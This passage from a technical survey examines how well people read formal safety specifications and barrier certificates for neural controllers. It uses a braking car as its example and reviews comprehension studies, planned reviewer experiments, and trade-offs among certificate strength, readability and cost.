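If experience helps, training might too. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested active learning in *STL*, a follow-up that shares one author, Siu, with the first study. Active learning is a standard teaching method in which learners work on problems themselves instead of just reading or listening. One group learned without it, another with it, and a third with it and with feedback. Accuracy over the whole experiment was 65%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, so roughly one verdict in three was wrong. The three groups did not differ significantly. The average is higher than the earlier 45%, but active learning cannot explain the gain, since the group without it did about as well.

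Changing the form of the specification has had a larger effect. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (Luo and Liu, 2024) breaks one long formula into levels. For example, a robot arm might have to place a circle first, then a diamond and a star in either order, and finally a heart. The usual formula combines the conditions for placing each block and for their order in one long expression. The hierarchical version has one line that puts three stages in sequence and three short lines below it that define the stages.

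Participants saw a formula and chose the matching instruction from four English descriptions. They were right in 69 of 80 cases (86.3%) with the hierarchical formulas, taking 47 seconds on average, and in 52 of 80 (65%) with the flat ones, taking 78 seconds. The effect is encouraging, but the study was small. Luo and Liu recruited 25 people with a science or engineering background and excluded five whose accuracy was low, so the figures describe people who had already grasped the logic. The paired formulas were not exactly equivalent, and participants only had to recognise what a formula describes, which is easier than judging whether every behaviour it permits is safe.

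Some evaluations ask people for their opinion of a specification instead of testing what they understood. *SpecSyn* (2026), for example, uses language models to write specifications for existing software. Seventeen graduate students trained in the specification language rated its output from 1 to 5 on how well it helped them understand the code and how well it captured the code's purpose. Their ratings did not differ significantly from those for the reference specifications, which were treated as correct. These ratings may not reflect actual understanding, since Siu and colleagues' participants preferred the text format but were no more accurate with it.

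*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes two aids for users who cannot read the formula a language model writes for them. The model explains which part of the requirement each part of the formula expresses, and a separate program draws the formula as a timeline. The timeline is more trustworthy because it is computed from the formula itself. A model that misunderstood the requirement may explain what the formula should mean instead of what it does mean. For the rule about braking below 50 m, it might write "the car always brakes" beside a formula that has no G.

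Other projects try to teach the logic more effectively. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, describe the LTL Tutor, a free website with multiple-choice questions. Each wrong option corresponds to a known misconception, and a learner who chooses one gets more questions on that point. By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. A missing "always" was the most common cause, as in the surveys. Bisping, Loch and colleagues (2026), in *Tempus fugit*, present a browser game in which players can cast a spell only when a temporal formula is true, so they have to learn to read the formulas to win. They intend it as a first introduction to logic, to be followed by ordinary teaching. An assessor would need far more practice than either project requires, particularly at finding faults.

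It may be better not to ask people to read the formula. In Roy and Huang's method, a person only says whether particular runs are acceptable, and the program works out the formula. It keeps a list of candidate formulas, picks two, and shows the person a run that satisfies one but not the other. For the car, the candidates might be "the car stands still at some moment" and "the car stops and stays stopped". The program would show the run in which the car stops and then drives into the obstacle. When the person rejects that run, the program discards every candidate it satisfies.

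In tests on 36 target formulas, the program identified all of them when it compared every rival candidate, and it needed on average fewer than seven questions beyond ten initial examples. But these tests replaced the person with a program that knew the right formula and always labelled runs correctly. One wrong label from a real person would permanently eliminate the correct formula. The approach is promising because Greenman and colleagues' participants did comparatively well at judging single runs, but it needs a test with people.

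### Barrier functions and plots are different tasks

All of these experiments used logical specifications, so their accuracy figures do not apply to a reviewer who reads p − v²/10 or looks at a plot of a safe set.

The reviewer would probably do better here. The formula has no temporal operators, so nobody can forget an "always" or misread an "until". The barrier theorem covers the infinitely many runs, so she only has to consider states. If she doubts the formula, she can plug in numbers and compare the result with a stopping distance.

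But a reviewer who checks only one confirming example could be misled here as well. The parabola and the two-second rule p ≥ 2v both give the correct 40 m at 20 m/s, so both look right if she tries only that speed. At 25 m/s, the two-second rule accepts a distance of 50 m, although the car needs 62.5 m to stop. If she had both curves, a plot of distance against speed up to 30 m/s would show them crossing at 20 m/s. For a plant with six state variables, she would see only a few slices, and a slice that looks right may tempt her to approve the rest.

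### How to test a reviewer's checklist

A manufacturer or authority might respond to these findings with a checklist that requires the reviewer to try the formula at several speeds, compare the brake limit with the test report, and describe one run that meets the specification and still ends in an accident, or explain why there is none. The last item counters the tendency to look for a single good run. Siu and colleagues similarly suggest learning from professions that look for broken rules, such as auditing and quality assurance.

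Whether the checklist helps is an empirical question, and a modest experiment could answer it. The organisers prepare short certificate files for the braking car, each with the claim, the assumptions, the formula, a plot and the supporting documents. Half of the files are sound. Each of the others contains one planted fault, for example:

- The formula has v²/20 in place of v²/10, so it accepts a car 25 m away at 20 m/s.
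- The unsafe set ignores the 1.5 m between the sensor and the bumper.
- The certificate assumes b = 5, but the attached brake tests measured 3 m/s² on wet roads, where the car may also drive.
- The checksum of the installed network differs from that of the verified one.

Reviewers then judge the files with or without the checklist, by random assignment, and rate their confidence in each verdict.

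The faults planted in the certificates should be mistakes that engineers have made in real projects. Prasad and colleagues point out that random changes to a formula make poor wrong answers because nobody would be tempted by them, so they alter formulas to match real misconceptions. The people who plant the faults should not write the checklist, or it will just list the planted faults.

*Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) plans a related experiment to compare how well people understand the same specification in two formal languages. Several of its precautions would suit a test of certificates. The organisers fix the procedure before anyone takes part. Someone who did not write the specifications writes the questions, working from a plain-English statement of what each specification should mean. A version in ordinary mathematical notation serves as a baseline, to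 separate readability from familiarity. One specification contains a deliberately wrong clause, to catch people who answer from memory instead of reading.

The plan also includes trap questions, which the specification does not answer. For the car, a trap question might be "Does this certificate show that the car will stop?" It does not, because p ≥ 0 also holds for a car that creeps towards the obstacle for ever without reaching it. A reviewer who answers "yes" thinks the certificate proves more than it does.

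The result should be two numbers, the share of faulty files that reviewers reject and the share of sound files they reject. A single accuracy figure can be misleading, since a reviewer who approves everything scores 50% when half the files are sound. It can also fail to show a change in caution. If the checklist raises rejections of faulty files from 40% to 70% and rejections of sound files from 10% to 40%, reviewers have become more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart.

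The share of faulty files matters too. Most certificates that reach an assessor have already passed a verifier and an internal review, so she may see many sound ones in a row and come to expect them. Siu and colleagues note that nobody knows how such expectations combine with the tendency to approve. A second round with a fault in only one file out of ten would be closer to an assessor's working conditions.

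The organisers need nearly 100 independent judgements of faulty files in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 40% to 60% in the share of faults found, at the usual 5% significance level. Judgements by the same reviewer are not independent, so if each reviewer judges one faulty file, the experiment needs almost 200 reviewers. Few authorities employ that many assessors who know about neural controllers. The organisers could have each assessor judge several files and account for the repetition in the analysis, or they could first run a pilot with engineering students to drop the checklist items that plainly don't help.

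## How strength, readability and cost trade against one another

A reviewer who cannot follow a certificate may ask the developer for a simpler one. The simpler certificate may cover fewer safe states or take the developer much longer to find. To compare certificates, we need separate measures of strength, readability and cost.

### Three scales

A certificate's strength has four parts: the share of states it covers, how long it covers them, the disturbances it tolerates, and whether it rules out an accident or only limits its probability. Improving one can weaken another. *StochasticBarrier.jl* (Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 − (η + Nβ) as a lower bound on the probability that a system with random noise stays safe for N steps, where η is the highest starting risk score and β is the score's permitted growth per step. A certificate that guarantees a 98% probability of safety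 over 100 steps may therefore guarantee nothing over 10,000.

Readability depends on how many symbols someone has to read, whether they have a physical meaning, and whether people have shown in a test that they understand them. In p ≥ v²/10, the only constant is twice the braking limit. One of the barriers in Taheri and colleagues' benchmark is

(x₁ − 4.5)² + (x₂ − 1.5)² + x₃² + x₄² − 25,

with the opposite sign convention. It has four state variables but is still easy to read, because the system comes to rest at (4.5, 1.5, 0, 0) and the safe set is a ball of radius 5 around that point. A barrier network with two inputs and two layers of 64 units has 4,417 weights, none with a physical meaning. Nobody has yet filled in the third part of the scale for barriers, since the comprehension experiments in the previous section all used temporal logic.

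A certificate can also contain many numbers that are each easy to interpret. The toolbox of Mazouz and colleagues can compute barriers that assign one number to each cell of a grid. For the car, cells of 1 m by 1 m/s would need 2,000 numbers, but each number plus Nβ would be an upper bound on the risk of starting in that cell.

Cost includes the work of finding the certificate, checking it, and redoing that work after a change. An expert may need days to derive a rule but only have to do it once, while a neural certificate that trains in a minute may need retraining whenever the controller changes.

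Developers can often make a certificate stronger by making it longer. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) uses a separate barrier function for each time step, which gave higher safety probabilities than a single function on all its benchmark systems. But a polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has 15 coefficients, so a certificate with one such polynomial for each of 50 steps would have 750.

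### Six rules for the car

The table compares rules for the braking car over all speeds up to 20 m/s and distances up to 100 m. Each rule accepts a state if p is at least the value shown. The last column gives the share of initial states (50 to 100 m) that the rule accepts.

| Required distance | States kept | Distance at 20 m/s | Invariant under full braking | Initial states kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
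| v²/10 | 86.7% | 40 m | yes | 100% |
| Twenty-unit network | 85.7% | 42 m | yes | 100% |
| Four-unit network | 81.3% | 50 m | yes | 100% |
| 2v | 80% | 40 m | only up to 10 m/s | 100% |
| The larger of 2v and 4v − 20 | 75% | 60 m | yes | 98.8% |
| 4v | 60% | 80 m | yes | 88.8% |

No certificate can keep more than 86.7%, because no controller can save the other states.

The rule p ≥ 4v needs no square, so a driver could apply it in her head. Under full braking, p − 4v changes at the rate 20 − v, which is never negative up to 20 m/s. With any smaller multiple of v, the rate would be negative at 20 m/s. But the rule requires 80 m at that speed, where 40 m is enough, and it leaves out about 11% of the initial states, so it can't prove that the car is safe from all of them.

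The two-second rule, p ≥ 2v, accepts only states from which full braking works, but it is not invariant. A car 40 m away at 20 m/s satisfies it exactly. After one second of full braking, the car is 22.5 m away at 15 m/s, and the rule now requires 30 m. The car still stops in time, but it has left the set, so the boundary check fails. The rule is still a correct list of safe starting states, because every state with p ≥ 2v at these speeds also lies within the parabola's safe set, p ≥ v²/10. The rule that people read can therefore differ from the set used in the proof.

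Coverage alone understates the value of p ≥ 4v. On a wet road with b = 3, the parabola v²/10 fails at every speed, while p ≥ 4v stays invariant up to 12 m/s. The straight line tolerates weaker brakes because it rejects low-speed states that the parabola accepts.

For this car there is almost no trade-off, because the strongest rule is also one of the shortest. A trade-off appears only if the reader insists on straight lines or if nobody has found the formula, and for most plants nobody has found it.

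### Comparisons on the same systems

Developers usually report their own method's results on their own examples. A few publications compare several methods on the same systems, but rarely under equal conditions.

Cao and colleagues compared LLM2Cert with five other programs that both find and check certificates, allowing 40 minutes per system. Each program ran only on the systems it supports. The fourth column shows how many certificates passed a recheck without tolerances or excluded regions.

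| Program | Systems supported | Verified by its own standard | Valid under strict conditions | Verified by LLM2Cert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomials found with the solver Z3 | 8 | 0 | – | 8 |
| FOSSIL 2.0 (neural) | 49 | 8 | 5 | 38 |
| Neural barriers checked with linear bounds | 8 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| Formulas from reinforcement learning | 7 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Polynomial networks checked with sums of squares | 8 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
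| At least one of the five | 51 | 19 | 11 | 40 |

LLM2Cert verified 23 systems that none of the others did, and the others verified two that it did not. Several features of the comparison favour LLM2Cert. Its developers assembled the benchmark and deliberately added the kinds of system that solvers handle badly. Most of the systems come from published papers, which the language model may have seen in training. The table also counts successes without measuring strength, so p ≥ 4v and p ≥ v²/10 would score the same. Cao and colleagues accept whatever safe set the proposed formula gives, whereas earlier methods often try to make it as large as possible.

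The same experiments show that relying on a smaller trusted program, by having Lean's kernel check every step, can make verification slower and less successful. On the 41 polynomial systems that LLM2Cert had verified, SMT solvers alone took 1.65 seconds on average. Lean alone verified only 30 of them and took 512 seconds on average, about 300 times as long. On the 40 systems with functions such as sines, however, Lean alone verified 34, compared with the solvers' 18.

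Kranzlmüller and colleagues compared their neural barriers with PRoTECT, a tool that finds polynomial barriers by sum-of-squares programming. PRoTECT solved six of the 13 systems on which the neural method always succeeded. Most of its seven failures are little evidence about how well polynomials work as certificates, because PRoTECT does not accept non-polynomial equations, which rules out five systems, and it describes sets of states as boxes, which do not fit one system's parabola-shaped unsafe region. The neural method was faster on four of the six systems that both solved. On a system with eight state variables, it took 1.0 second and PRoTECT took 67.8. PRoTECT was faster on the other two, which each have two variables. The reported results do not include how many states either method's certificates cover.

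Polynomials did better in an older comparison. On a linear system with random noise, *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) obtained about the same safety probability from both kinds of barrier, but the polynomial took minutes and the network a few hours. The paper used a network with three layers of 128 units for every system, which is probably far larger than a linear one needs. Networks have a clearer advantage when the safe set is not convex, as when a car may pass a parked van on either side but not drive through it. *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2024) notes that sum-of-squares barriers become very conservative in such cases.

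Vertovec and colleagues took more care to be fair when they compared their verifier with dReal and found it much faster. They ran both programs on identically trained networks, and did not compare their verifier's times with those of verifiers for ReLU networks, because their networks use tanh.

Better methods can also improve strength and readability while reducing solver time. *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) covers the safe states with a collection of barriers and counts a state as certified if any barrier accepts it. It compares two ways of representing a robot's equations. With 1,000 samples for the search, the better representation certified over 99% of test states on both models, using 7 and 6 barriers. The other certified 97.7% and 94.4%, using 26 and 15 barriers, and took about four to nine times as much solver time.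 A developer whose certificate is weak and long may therefore only need a better method.

### Cruise control under three approaches

Teuber and colleagues' method proves that a network obeys a control envelope. They tested it on a cruise controller with four layers of 64 units, using an envelope whose invariant is the braking parabola. The first network chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, so they trained it twice more, starting about 13% of the runs in the unsafe regions. Their tool then proved in 124 seconds that the network is safe for unlimited time, except in a tiny region at distances of up to 0.08, where a backup controller has to brake.

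Four tools that compute reachable sets were run on the same task, but for only 0.009% of the states. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving. JuliaReach, CORA and POLAR returned "unknown" in every configuration tried.

This comparison is lopsided. The reachability tools had to compute how the cars move, while the envelope already included that work. They were also 2022 versions run by a rival team. The tools in this year's ARCH-COMP took about 3 seconds or less to verify 5 seconds of driving with a different cruise controller. The result still shows that reachability tools are poorly suited to proving safety for unlimited time up to the edge of the safe set.

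A further experiment shows that the way such a proof is set up can let an unsafe network pass. Teuber and colleagues used NNV to check whether any path leaves the invariant. Because NNV doesn't accept curved regions, they replaced the curves with boxes and straight lines and left out speeds close to the edge. With one choice of settings, the retrained network passed over a short range of distances, but so did the original network, which has known crashes. Leaving out the edge had removed the states where a bad decision does the most harm.

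The comparison with general SMT solvers is fairer, since they received the same network and condition. On the retrained network, Z3 and its variant Z3++ returned "unknown" after 30 and 38 minutes, three solvers reached the 12-hour limit, and Mathematica ran out of memory.

### The kinds of certificate side by side

The table sums up typical cases from the earlier sections. Individual systems can be much easier or harder.

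| Certificate | Guarantee | What a person reads | Cost to find and check | After retraining the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound from test runs | A failure rate, at a stated confidence | One number and a description of the tests | 1,000 clean runs for a bound of 0.3% | Run all the tests again |
| Short barrier formula | Unlimited time | One line | Seconds to minutes if a program finds one | Check the formula against the new network |
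| Neural barrier | Unlimited time | Plots, or thousands of weights | Seconds to hours, mostly for plants with few state variables | Check again, and often train again |
| Reachable set | Usually seconds of operation | Plots over time | Under a second to about an hour | Compute again |
| Value function on a grid | Unlimited time once it has settled | Plots of slices | 100 times the memory for each added variable, at 100 points each | Nothing, if a filter enforces it |
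| Control envelope | Unlimited time | A rule, from one line to many | Up to days of expert work, then minutes to hours for the network | Check only the network |
| Decision tree | Often a fixed number of steps | The controller itself, from three tests to thousands | Seconds for small trees, but memory can run out over long horizons | Nothing, if the tree is the controller |

### Dividing the work

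Strength and readability conflict most when people must approve the same certificate that proves the network safe. A certificate that follows every bend of a complicated safe set will be long, but reviewers need a short one. A control envelope separates approval from proof, since people approve the rule and a machine checks the network against it. For the braking car, there is no tradeoff, because the rule can permit every safe action and still fit on one line.

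A neural barrier can be divided in a similar way. The four-unit network for the car accepts every state with p ≥ 2.5v and no state with p < v²/10, and a verifier can prove both facts. The reviewer can read "the car is safe whenever p ≥ 2.5v", which covers 75% of the states and every initial state. This rule is not invariant above 12.5 m/s, but it doesn't have to be, because the safety proof relies on the network.

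People have to find a readable safety rule and prove it, and developers may have to retrain the network until it obeys. A network that drives safely in a way the rule does not cover fails the check. The rule may also be long. The conditions for aircraft collision avoidance, for example, are nested up to nine levels deep.

Automated verification also has limits. The largest networks Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLU units. In the worst case, the running time grows as 2 to the power M + N + 2ᴵ, where M is the number of comparisons in the rule, N the number of units and I the number of inputs. The last term, 2ᴵ, is 4 for a cruise controller with two inputs. They report that their tool is much faster in practice than this worst case when there are few inputs.

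### Controllers that work from camera images

A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 inputs, and 2¹⁰²⁴ has 309 digits. Some verifiers handle networks with hundreds of thousands of units, but Teuber and colleagues point out that these verifiers analyse only tiny fractions of the input space, such as small changes to one picture.

The main problem, which a faster verifier would not solve, is that nobody can write a condition on distance and speed as a condition on pixels. That would require a mathematical definition of which images show, for example, an obstacle 38 m away, in rain, at dusk, and partly hidden by a cyclist.

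Engineers can keep the readable rule by splitting the controller in two, so that one network estimates the distance from the image and the controller acts on the estimate. If the estimate is never more than 2 m too long, the rule becomes "estimate minus 2 m is at least v²/10", and the proof about the controller is as strong as before. But the 2 m figure comes from tests. If testers record the largest error in each of 999 drives, a conformal bound gives a 99.9% probability that the error in the next drive will not exceed the largest one recorded, provided that the next drive resembles the test drives. The guarantee for the whole car is then no better than 99.9% per drive, however rigorous the rest of the proof is.

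If a second sensor, such as a radar, measures the distance, a monitor can enforce the rule while the camera network drives, and no proof about images is necessary. This works for obstacles that the radar detects reliably, but not for a red traffic light, because only the camera can tell that the light is red. The rule "stop before the line when the light is red" is short and easy to understand, but the only evidence that the car recognises a red light is statistical.
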